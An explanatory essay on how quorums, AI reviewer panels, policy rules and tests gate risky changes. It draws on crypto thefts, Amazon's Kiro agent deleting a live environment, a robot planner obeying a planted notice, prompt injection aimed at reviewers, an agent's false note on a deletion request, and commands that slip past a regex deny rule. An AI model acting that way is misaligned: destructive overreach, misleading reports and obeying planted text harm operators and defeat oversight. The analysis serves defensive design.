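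The signers saw a routine internal transfer on the screen, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. An analyst cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* said the signers approved it blindly, without verifying the full details on their hardware devices. That description is fair, but blaming the signers would be harsh if the devices displayed only encoded data. A fourth signer would have helped little, because that person would have looked at the same false screen.

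### What the approvers have to contribute

A quorum's approval is good evidence that a change is acceptable only if each approver sees the real change, judges what it would do, and relies on information that could be right when the other approvers' information is wrong. Bybit's signers did not see the real change. Liquid's signers had a real withdrawal request, but the same program misled them all about the tokens behind it. Drift's signers either did not see the change or did not judge what it would do.

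It is perhaps too much to expect all of this from every approver every time. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) requires only that every quorum that could release a signature include at least one honest participant who verifies the request independently. If that participant refuses, that quorum fails.

If a quorum is t of n approvers, at least n − t + 1 of the n must verify independently. Otherwise, there would be enough careless approvers to form a quorum by themselves.

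| Rule | Keys a thief needs | Absences it tolerates | Independent verifiers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 (Drift) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 11-of-15 (Liquid) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

A low threshold is convenient, but it requires more of the signers to be reliable. At Drift, four of the five had to be reliable, since any two careless members could give everything away. At Liquid, five reliable signers would have been enough, but only if they had checked the tokens using software without the same flaw.

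Syed and colleagues wrote their proposal in response to a theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto* (2026), the attacker moved about $6.36 billion out of wallets on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance said it had found no evidence of leaked private keys. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, it suggested that the attacker had used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals.

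On nine of the blockchains, the money left in ordinary signed transfers. TRM concluded from this that Binance's own signing system had signed for the attacker, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*. All of this is preliminary, and Binance later said there were further points of entry. But if TRM is right, splitting the key among several machines would not have helped unless some of those machines checked the requests themselves.

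In Syed and colleagues' proposed protocol, the customer confirms the recipient, amount, asset and network with a service separate from the one that prepares withdrawals. That service sends a signed record of the instruction directly to the verifying signers. Each verifying signer decodes the proposed transaction, compares it with the record, and holds the request if anything differs or the decoder doesn't recognise part of the transaction. Before anyone signs, a shared database marks the record as used and charges the payment against a spending cap. Changes to who controls a wallet, such as the change at Bybit, need a separate approval process.

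A small prototype rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. Another test gave the attacker the key of the service that records customers' instructions. The false instructions then passed every comparison, but a cap of 100 units limited the loss. The attacker got 90 units in payments, and the other 10 were reserved for fees. The cap limits losses only within a fixed period, so if it reset every hour, an attacker could steal again every hour. The prototype used invented records and no multiparty signing, so it did not test the requirement that every quorum include an honest verifier.

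### Human approval of AI-written changes

A software team that requires a colleague to approve each change is using a small quorum. Amazon's recent outages show how much people expect of this rule now that AI agents make some of the changes.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which interrupted a cost-tracking tool for customers in one region of mainland China for 13 hours. Amazon disputed that AI was the cause. It blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

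The two accounts are mostly compatible. Someone had granted excessive permissions, and the agent used them for a destructive step that nobody else had to approve. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would help only if the reviewer learned what the agent was about to do. An agent that chooses its steps as it goes may decide to delete something after the reviewer has approved the session, so the reviewer has to approve the individual command.

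In March the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon again disputed the explanation, saying that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. If so, the outages are poor evidence about the quality of AI-written code, though the rule could still be sensible. Senior engineers are probably better judges of a change's effects, but there are fewer of them, and each would have more to read.

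The measured evidence on tired or hurried reviewers is suggestive but limited. The best-known figures come from a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sells review software. When reviewers read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. This may be partly because people read simple code quickly and it has fewer defects. If we take 400 lines an hour as a careful pace, a day's output from an agent that writes 10,000 lines a day would take 25 hours to read.

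More recently, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Users could review carefully and still approve that many, since most requests are presumably harmless. To judge their review, we would need to know how often they stop the harmful requests, which an overall approval rate doesn't measure.

Human reviewers can also share the agent's mistake. Suppose the database agent attaches a note to its deletion request that wrongly says the directory holds old backups that are safe to delete. If three administrators rely on the note when they sign, all three approvals are based on the same false information.

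### Delays and independent decoding

A time delay gives people outside the quorum a chance to object. The gate publishes an approved change, waits for a fixed period, and then executes it unless someone with the right to cancel has done so. BlockSec argues that a delay would have given Drift time to identify and block the transfer of control. A delay works only if someone is watching, recognises the danger before the period ends, and has a power to cancel that the attacker cannot remove first.

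The delay also has to start when the gate publishes the complete change. At Drift, the attacker apparently held the final approvals for at least a day before using them, so a 24-hour delay counted from signing could have run out before anyone outside saw the proposal.

Delays are harmful when a change is urgent, such as a repair for a security hole that attackers are already using. A common compromise is to let a few people pause the system immediately but make everything else wait. Syed and colleagues warn that a pause function must not become another way to move funds.

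Independent decoding helps approvers see what they are signing. Each approver's own device translates the exact bytes awaiting signature into a readable list of effects, without relying on the interface that prepared the request. At Bybit, the screen showed a transfer, but a correct decoder would have shown that the transaction replaced the wallet's controlling code. European payment rules already include a version of this idea. The code that authorises a payment must be specific to its amount and payee, and must stop working if either changes.

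The same approach can keep an AI agent within its instructions. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that must take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103, and the language model that plans its route treats the notice as an order. The operator has already signed a structured record of the mission, and a gate checks every action against that record. In 240 attack trials, the planning models followed a false instruction 109 times, and the gate rejected every resulting action. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary. The gate would also have enforced a mistake by the operator, such as signing for the wrong station.

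A decoder works best when the harm is visible in the change itself, as it was at Bybit. For the backup deletion, even a perfect decoder would show only "delete everything in /backups/active/", which the administrators already know. Under the 3-of-5 rule, at least three of them would have to open the directory themselves, or try restoring the database without it, before deciding whether to sign.

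## Panels of AI reviewers as approvers

Administrators who have to open a directory before every deletion will probably stop doing so eventually. A language model could read the file listing, the backup schedule and the agent's log within seconds, and would not tire after a hundred requests. AI models could therefore serve as the approvers. Each model would judge the content of a change and sign its vote, and the gate would count the votes. He and Yu developed this idea in Semantic Quorum Assurance, the design for which they invented the backup scenario.

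### How the panel decides

For the backup deletion, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The agent submits its request, which He and Yu call a contract, together with the signed log of its work, the evidence chain. The log also records how the agent explained its plan.
2. The control plane gives the contract a consequence score between 0 and 1. The score depends on the change's worst feature: its reach combined with the privilege it needs, its irreversibility, or the sensitivity of the data. Thin or outdated evidence raises the score. A deletion scores high because nobody can undo it, even if it affects only one directory.
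3. The control plane selects reviewers from a register. Each reviewer combines a model with a role, such as security auditor or backup specialist, and has its own signing key. A higher score calls for more reviewers and allows less correlation between their past errors.
4. Each reviewer runs in a sealed container without network or write access. It receives the contract, the evidence and a copy of the relevant system state, and votes for or against.
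5. Each reviewer signs a record of its vote, confidence and reasons. The record includes hashes of the contract and the evidence, and a counter that advances with every admitted change, so an old approval cannot be replayed later.
6. The control plane bundles the records into a "quorum proof". The gate checks the signatures, repeats the selection and the count, and only then lets the change through.

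Reviewer selection follows a fixed procedure so the gate can repeat it. Otherwise, a compromised control plane could keep trying reviewers until it found lenient ones.

The count is a weighted sum. If wᵢ is a reviewer's weight in the relevant field and cᵢ its confidence, the panel approves when

Σ wᵢcᵢ ≥ τ,

where the sum covers the reviewers who voted in favour and the threshold τ rises with the consequence score. The control plane sets cᵢ mainly from the reviewer's past accuracy, since a model's own statement of confidence is a poor guide. Reviewers in critical roles also have a veto. If the backup specialist rejects the deletion with enough confidence, the other votes don't matter.

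After an accident, the signed votes show which reviewer approved which exact change and for what stated reasons, so the operator can find a reviewer that keeps making the same mistake and lower its weight. But a valid signature doesn't show that the reviewer's reasons were good.

He and Yu's sample contract includes an invariant called "active-restores-exist", which requires the number of storage volumes labelled as database backups to be above zero. A reviewer would need to notice that the invariant would still hold if every file on such a volume were deleted, because the volume itself would remain.

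### Gate integrity and semantic assurance

He and Yu make two claims about the design, with very different support. The first, which they call gate integrity, is the guarantee described earlier that no change gets in without valid approvals. They argue for it from stated assumptions.

The second claim, semantic assurance, is that the probability of admitting an unsafe change stays below a "residual risk". This risk is the sum of the probabilities of every pattern of reviewer errors that would let an unsafe change through, so the claim is close to a definition. The sum is only as accurate as those probabilities, which have to come from testing the reviewers.

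In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) test enforcement on its own. They describe a gate where several evaluators sign one structured record of a proposed change, its context, the applicable rules and the limits of any permission. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three classes of evaluator, and some classes can veto changes to protected resources. The gate then issues a credential for that one action, typically valid for five minutes if the action is destructive.

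In a simulation with 10,000 changes, this gate blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones, while a simpler policy check let 336 of them through. Auditors could reconstruct 99.9% of the decisions from the signed records, compared with 23% from standard logs. The evaluators took 24 milliseconds on average, so most were presumably ordinary programs rather than language models. He and Yu present the results as evidence that the gate enforces its configured rules, not that the rules are right. They add that a panel gives less protection than its size suggests if its members share a data source or a blind spot.

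### The experiment

To estimate semantic assurance, He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios from templates, covering databases, access permissions and the cluster-management system Kubernetes. They used 100 to calibrate the reviewers. The main results come from 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios that they had held back, each run five times.

| Who decides | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
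| Static rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposer, checking itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The diverse panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The diverse panel approved about 2 unsafe changes in 600 trials. It took a median of 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes, which had two reviewers, and 4.12 seconds for high-risk changes, which had seven. A check cost between half a cent and eight cents. He and Yu did not test human reviewers. They assumed a median wait of 12 minutes for human approval and did not estimate how many unsafe changes people would catch.

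They also removed parts of the design one at a time. Without vetoes, the panel approved 3.7% of unsafe changes, and with equal confidence for all reviewers it approved 2.1%. Dropping the diversity requirements raised the figure to 6.9%. With generic roles instead of specialised ones, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones. Dropping the diversity requirements altogether may have done less harm than this because panels chosen without them probably still contained a mixture of models and roles.

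So the role instructions mattered a great deal. He and Yu, who are building the system, wrote both the instructions and the hazards, and also assigned the labels. For example, one role is a backup and recovery reviewer, and one hazard is the deletion of the only backup. This is acceptable for a first prototype, but an operator's real accidents will include kinds that nobody wrote a role for.

The single-model panel used only a small, fast model, whereas the diverse panel could draw on two leading models from different providers. The gap between the two panels, 21.0% versus 0.3%, therefore reflects ability as well as diversity. The missing comparison is with one strong model, separate from the proposer and given good instructions, reviewing alone.

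A simulation in the same paper gives a hint of how that might have turned out. He and Yu resampled the reviewers' results to make their errors increasingly correlated. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 8.4% when the errors were fully correlated. Reviewers who always err together perform about as well as one reviewer, so a single member of the panel might approve about 8% of unsafe changes. The vetoes and weights make this a rough inference, but it suggests that much of the improvement on the proposer's 18.5% could come from having even one independent reviewer.

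The 34.7% error rate reported for the fixed-rule baseline is puzzling. Fixed rules should give the same answer in all five runs of a scenario, so their error rate should be a whole number of scenarios out of 120. But 41 scenarios would be 34.2% and 42 would be 35.0%. Perhaps the requests varied between runs. The scenarios and result tables that He and Yu plan to release may explain the discrepancy.

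The most serious limitation is that the 0.3% measures only how well the panel reads a record that contains enough evidence. In the test version of the backup scenario, the system state supplied to the reviewers shows that the volume holds the only restorable copy, so a careful reader can find the danger. But at the two companies with identical inventories, the record did not include what the files were for, so careful reading would not have helped. He and Yu wrote 40 ambiguous scenarios with missing evidence but excluded them from the main results.

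### Why shared errors matter

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of unsafe changes, and the gate allows a change only if all three approve. If their errors are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of unsafe changes.

Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading log entry that all three believe. The shared cause affects 3% of unsafe changes, and all three reviewers miss those. On the other 97%, each misses independently with some probability p. Since each reviewer still misses 10% overall,

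0.03 + 0.97p = 0.10,

which gives p ≈ 0.072. The share that all three miss is then

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072³ ≈ 0.030.

The panel misses about 3% of unsafe changes, 30 times as many as it would if the reviewers' errors were independent. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 3%.

A common way to summarise this is the effective number of votes. Let r be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If one reviewer's errors have variance σ², the average over n independent reviewers has variance σ²/n. With correlation, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of independent reviewers that would give the same variance is

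n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.25 no panel is worth more than four independent votes by this measure.

The formula describes how much information the votes contain, and it is easy to misuse. In the example above, r is about 0.28, so the three reviewers have 1.9 effective votes. The panel misses 3% of unsafe changes, whereas raising 0.1 to the power 1.9 would give an estimate of a little over 1%.

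Pairwise correlations don't determine the answer either. In the example, any two reviewers both miss about 3.5% of unsafe changes, so all three could miss anywhere from none to 3.5% together, depending on how much those overlaps coincide. He and Yu's selection rule limits only pairwise correlations, and they acknowledge that it may overlook failures that three or more reviewers share. Their calibration set also had only 30 unsafe scenarios, so a reviewer with a 10% miss rate would have missed about three, too few to estimate reliably how its misses overlap with another reviewer's.

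### How often AI judges err together

Two studies from 2026 measured these correlations directly, though not for changes to computer systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers to a question was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. The main panel had ten judges, built by giving each of five small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) two styles of instruction. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, for which the formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 effective votes, matching the paper's figure.

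More capable judges made more correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on one dataset. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one, so choosing one model from each provider, the simplest way to diversify a panel, may not make its errors much more independent.

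Hossain and colleagues also found that measured correlation can be misleading. In one test, they altered the reference labels so that a group of judges was wrong on the same items. The panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so an operator watching only the correlation would have thought the panel was improving.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on a different task, deciding how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts the other. The test used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39 and the nine judges had 2.18 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent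 judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of these items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes barely helped, even when they had access to the correct answers.

The items were contentious, which probably makes the results look worse than they would for clear-cut errors. Only 18% of the items had at least 80% agreement among the human labellers, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. But even on that easier 18%, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli notes that correlations may differ in code review, which the study did not cover.

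*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) cites an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Different people independently wrote programs to the same specification, but the programs generally did not fail independently. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, and some changes are presumably difficult for every reviewer.

### The best case for panels

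The judge studies mostly tested majority voting, which is a poor rule for a gate. If every reviewer must approve a change, an unsafe change gets through only when all of them miss it. Such a panel never misses more unsafe changes than its best member does, however correlated the reviewers' errors are. Adding weaker reviewers to a strong one therefore never lets more unsafe changes through, whereas in a majority vote the weaker reviewers can outvote the strong one. He and Yu's vetoes use the same principle.

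Requiring unanimous approval also increases false rejections. Three reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% of safe changes would together reject up to 15%. AI reviewers already tend to reject too many correct changes. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware designs, each with a correct and a faulty version of the same design. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but the 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A unanimous panel that included the model with the 59% rate would block most of the useful work.

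There is some evidence that reviewers from different developers find different faults. In an unreviewed preprint, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another model found 56.7%, still missing more than 40%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from the outside model's ability, as Song acknowledges.

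Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising for independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of independent votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only the three leading models from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%.

Results for code review are similarly weak. In Mahmud's tests, a majority vote of three models from different providers only matched the best single model, at 97.4%. Taking five votes from the same model did not help because all five were identical on more than 90% of items. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) also reports that the best ensemble only tied with the best single reviewer of code patches, at 73.5%. When wrong approvals were weighted ten times as heavily as wrong rejections, every modular decision system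 in the study rejected all the patches.

Redundancy can still help when errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote several versions of the same program, and taking the majority output improved reliability in practice even though the versions shared faults. A panel could likewise catch many bad changes at a few cents each, which may be worthwhile if the operator doesn't treat the panel's agreement as proof.

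The case for a panel is strongest when its reviewers examine different evidence. If three models read the same log, a false entry in it will mislead all of them. If one reads the log, another lists the files, and a third examines the result of a trial restoration, a false log entry needn't mislead the other two. He and Yu's design allows for this by giving each reviewer its own list of data it may read. Different evidence probably matters more than different brands of model, but neither judge study varied the evidence.

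### Text that misleads a reviewer

A model has to read a change to judge it, and an attacker may have written part of what it reads. A patch comment, file name or log line can contain text that the model treats as an instruction or a trustworthy assurance. This weakness, called prompt injection, exists because a language model receives its instructions and the material it examines as one stream of text. It is also a shared cause of error, as in the calculation above, because every reviewer may read the same planted sentence.

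To reduce the danger of prompt injection, He and Yu pass the change as structured data, mark off untrusted text and mix models, so that wording that fools one model may not fool the rest. The sealed containers prevent a misled reviewer from altering the system, though it can still cast a bad vote. They still list prompt injection as an unsolved risk, and their results do not include a separate test of it.

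The evidence chain can also mislead reviewers without any attacker, because the proposer compiles it and may pass on its own mistake, as with the agent's false note to the three administrators. The reviewers' copy of the system state comes from the control plane, so it is the better source where the two disagree.

### What a convincing field test would need

A field test should use real changes rather than invented scenarios. On 42 hardware designs for which Mahmud had both real and artificial bugs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds for infrastructure changes, but if it did, a panel's miss rate in service would be about three times its rate on invented scenarios.

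The panel could first run in the background, voting on live changes while the existing approval process decides. If the panel decided, the changes it blocked would never run, and nobody would learn whether they would have done harm. People who did not build the system should label the changes without seeing the votes, and they should examine a sample of the approvals as well as the rejections. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a similar effort, in which a panel of models from several providers judges whether a failed test points to a real fault in a code change. Meta checked the panel on 600 cases and passes its verdicts to people. But the reported precision of over 98% is for recognising false alarms, and a gate's main danger is a wrong approval.

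The test would need many different unsafe changes. Suppose the panel always misses one kind, which makes up 2.5% of all unsafe changes. A random sample of 120 unsafe changes would include none of that kind about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 120 scenarios could not rule it out with much confidence. Running each scenario five times doesn't help, because it adds no new kinds of change. To show with the same confidence that the panel misses no more than 0.3% of unsafe changes, it would have to catch about 1,000 distinct ones without a miss.

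False rejections would also be a bigger problem in real use if unsafe changes are rarer there than in the tests. About a third of the scenarios in He and Yu's main results were unsafe. Suppose instead that one real change in 1,000 is unsafe. Among 100,000 changes, the panel would correctly stop nearly all of the 100 unsafe ones, but at a false rejection rate of 3.1% it would also stop about 3,100 safe ones. Whoever reviews the rejections would see about 31 false alarms for every real one. He and Yu object to human review partly because a stream of harmless requests makes people careless, and the same could happen to these reviewers.

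Finally, the test should compare the panel with the best single reviewer, given the same instructions and evidence, and with experienced engineers who have enough time to review the changes. It should include planted text written by people trying to fool the reviewers. It would also have to be repeated, because a provider can update a model without changing its name, and the measured error rates and correlations would then be those of the old version.

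## Rules and tests at the gate, and why none can decide every case

Most gates rely on fixed rules and tests, which are ordinary programs. They take almost no compute, give the same answer each time, and don't follow instructions planted in a log file. But He and Yu found that static rules approved more unsafe changes than their diverse panel of AI reviewers.

### One rule for the backup directory

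He and Yu's agent works in Kubernetes, a system that runs software in containers (isolated packages of a program and its files) across many machines. Requests to change the cluster go to a central program called the API server, which authenticates the caller, checks its permissions and then passes the request to a series of admission controllers. The Kubernetes documentation describes two phases. Mutating controllers may first alter the request, for example by filling in a default, and validating controllers then check the result. A single rejection stops the request. Requests that only read data skip this stage, so an admission controller cannot stop an agent from reading a password that its account is allowed to read.

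Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rule engine, often serves as a validating controller. The API server sends it the whole request as a structured record called `input`. A rule lists conditions, and if all of them hold, the rule adds a message to a set called `deny`. Any message in that set means refusal. Following the pattern in Open Policy Agent's *Policy Primer via Examples*, the company could protect its restore points like this:

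```
deny contains msg if {
    input.request.operation == "CONNECT"
    input.request.kind.kind == "PodExecOptions"
    command := concat(" ", input.request.object.command)
    regex.match("rm .*/backups/active", command)
    msg := "deleting active backups is forbidden"
}
```

The first two conditions pick out requests to run a command inside a container. The third line joins the words of the command into one string, and the fourth checks that string for the deletion command `rm` followed by the path. The agent's command, `rm -rf /backups/active/*`, matches, so the gate rejects it.

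Several equally harmful changes would pass:

- `find /backups/active -delete` removes the same files without using `rm`.
- The agent can open an interactive shell in the container and type the deletion there. The request then contains only the name of the shell. Engineers at the file-sharing company Box describe this problem in Kubernetes' *Using Admission Controllers to Detect Container Drift at Runtime* (2021): their controller cannot see commands typed inside a shell.
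- If a colleague has moved the restore points to /backups/old/, a command that deletes that directory doesn't match.

A more thorough rule would stop the first two. No pattern can deal with the third, because nothing in the request shows what the directory holds. For the same reason, the rule wrongly refuses the deletion at a company where /backups/active/ holds leftovers.

A rule can also miss facts that are in the request. The primer's first example requires every container image to come from a trusted registry, but it checks only the main list of containers. A Kubernetes request can also list "init containers", which run first to do setup work, and an untrusted image there would pass. The omission is reasonable in a tutorial, but it shows how easily a rule can cover less than its author intended.

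OPA can check a request against other records if someone loads them into it. The primer's second example denies a new web route if an existing route already uses the same address, which requires a list of all existing routes. Open Policy Agent's *Overview & Architecture* calls this context an "eventually consistent snapshot" of the cluster, so it can lag behind the real state. The snapshot would not help much with the backups, because Kubernetes keeps records of storage volumes but not of the files on them. The company would need a separate program that tries restoring from each copy and publishes the result where the rule can read it.

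### The same rule in Cedar

Suppose the company builds that program. It could then write its rule in Cedar, a policy language developed mainly at Amazon Web Services. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a policy as an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that says who may do what to which resource, and optional conditions. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and a single applicable `forbid` overrides every `permit`. For the backups, two policies would do:

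```
permit (principal == Agent::"database",
        action == Action::"DeleteDirectory", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"DeleteDirectory", resource)
unless { resource has otherCopies && resource.otherCopies > 0 };
```

The agent may delete a directory only if the record shows that another restorable copy exists. Without the test `resource has otherCopies`, a missing copy count would cause an error, and according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. That is cautious when the faulty policy is a `permit`, but ignoring a faulty `forbid` would let the deletion through. Cedar's validator exists partly to catch such mistakes before deployment. It checks each policy against a schema that lists each kind of resource's attributes.

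Cedar has no general loops and its policies cannot alter anything, so an evaluation always finishes and always gives the same result for the same inputs. These limits also make the policies easy to analyse. A tool translates them into logical formulas and passes these to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. In one example, a rewritten set of policies for a to-do list application was meant to behave like the original. The solver produced a request on which the two sets differed, which showed that interns could no longer see the lists they owned. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on average.

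The company could use the same analysis to prove that no request lets the agent delete a directory when `otherCopies` is zero. That is a much stronger result than any number of test requests would give. But Cedar takes the value of `otherCopies` from the application. If the inventory counts a copy that nobody can read, the policy can let the agent delete the last good copy even though the analysis is correct.

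### Changes that pass separately and fail together

An operator may check each change correctly and still lose the backups after several changes. Suppose the company has two restorable copies, A in /backups/active/ and an encrypted copy, B, on another volume. The gate has two sensible rules. It allows an agent to delete a copy if the inventory lists another one, and to delete an encryption key if no running service uses it.

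The agent first asks to delete an old key. No service uses the key, so the gate approves the request, but B was encrypted with that key. Later the agent asks to delete A. The inventory still lists B, so the gate approves that request too.

| Changes carried out | Copies listed | Copies that staff can restore |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | A, B |
| Key deleted | A, B | A |
| Copy A deleted | B | B |
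| Both | B | None |

Either change alone leaves a working backup, so the gate's error would have come with the second change, whichever order they were made in.

The condition that rules this out is easy to write down. Let I(s) mean that the invariant holds in state s, and let c(s) be the state after change c. The rules protect the invariant against every sequence of changes if, for all s and c,

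I(s) and Allow(c, s) ⇒ I(c(s)).

If the invariant holds at the start, it holds after the first admitted change, therefore after the second, and so on. The company's rules fail the condition because they check listed copies and running services, while the invariant concerns restorable copies. To meet it, the gate would have to work out how many restorable copies each change would leave, for key deletions as well as file deletions. That rule is simple to write once someone has noticed that keys matter, but noticing this beforehand is hard because a restoration may also depend on passwords, software versions and network routes.

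The condition also assumes that s is the state in which the change will run. One agent could ask to delete copy A at the same moment that another asks to delete copy B. If the gate checks both requests against the same snapshot, each deletion appears to leave one copy, so the gate could approve both and leave none. To prevent this, the gate has to finish one change and update its record before it checks the next, at least for changes that affect the same resource. This slows the system down, which is one reason large systems tolerate slightly outdated snapshots.

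### What a passed test suite shows

A rule inspects the description of a change, while a test runs the changed program and compares the result with what the test's author expected. When a patch passes a hundred tests, the team knows it gave the expected results on a hundred inputs in the test environment. To conclude anything about other inputs, the team has to assume that the program treats them similarly.

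Exhaustive testing is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Random sampling can give a statistical guarantee. If a program passes n independent tests drawn from the inputs it will meet in use, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 3/n of such inputs. But engineers usually pick test inputs by hand, and an attacker looks for inputs they didn't test.

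The best evidence on AI-written patches comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each problem, and automated tests grade it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the grades with the judgement of the software's maintainers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if considering them for release. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

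The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for how strict the reviewers were. To measure that, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR scaled the AI results accordingly. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when tests did.

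How much this matters for safety depends on why the patches were rejected. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a gate meant to prevent harm could allow. Others didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests missed it. The agents also had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

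Most of the errors were patches that passed the tests but that maintainers would not accept. METR also had maintainers review a sample of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found an acceptable patch for only one. In this small sample, failing the tests was a good reason to refuse a patch, and a much stronger reason than passing them was to accept one.

### The CrowdStrike update

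The checking program can also be wrong. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, millions of them according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's "sensor", which watches a computer for attacks, runs partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The company regularly sends the sensor small files that describe new attack patterns. These files contain configuration data rather than code, and a program called the Content Validator checks each one before release.

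CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through these steps:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern to the sensor. The file that defined the type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests all used a wildcard, meaning "anything matches", for the 21st input, as did the first patterns the company released. The sensor therefore never needed to look up the missing value.
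3. On 19 July the company prepared a pattern with a specific value to match in the 21st place. The Content Validator compared it with the definition, found room for 21 inputs and passed it.
4. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, into memory it had no business reading, and Windows crashed.

The validator checked the file against an incorrect description of the sensor, and earlier successes had made the error harder to notice. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's preliminary review, which gave "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" as one reason for releasing the file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) sets out to explain how the company protects these files from tampering, but signatures could not have caught this error because the file was the one CrowdStrike had meant to send.

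The company corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also changed its tests to try a specific value in every field, and began testing every new pattern instead of relying on the test of the pattern's type. It adopted staged releases as well, which limit the damage from faults the tests miss. Testing each new pattern in the sensor itself is perhaps the most useful of these measures for admission, because the result doesn't depend on whether the validator describes the sensor correctly. Loading the file on one ordinary Windows machine before release would very probably have revealed the crash.

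### Why no checker can judge every program

Each failure so far has a remedy, such as a better rule, a fresher record or another test. But no number of remedies can produce a perfect checker, a program that correctly determines whether any proposed code will do harm. This is true even if the program has complete information about the system.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which dates to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a program halts(p, x) could always determine whether program p eventually stops on input x. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs halts(p, p). If the result is "yes", D loops forever, and if it is "no", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if halts predicts that it stops, and stops if halts predicts that it loops forever. Either way halts is wrong, so it cannot exist.

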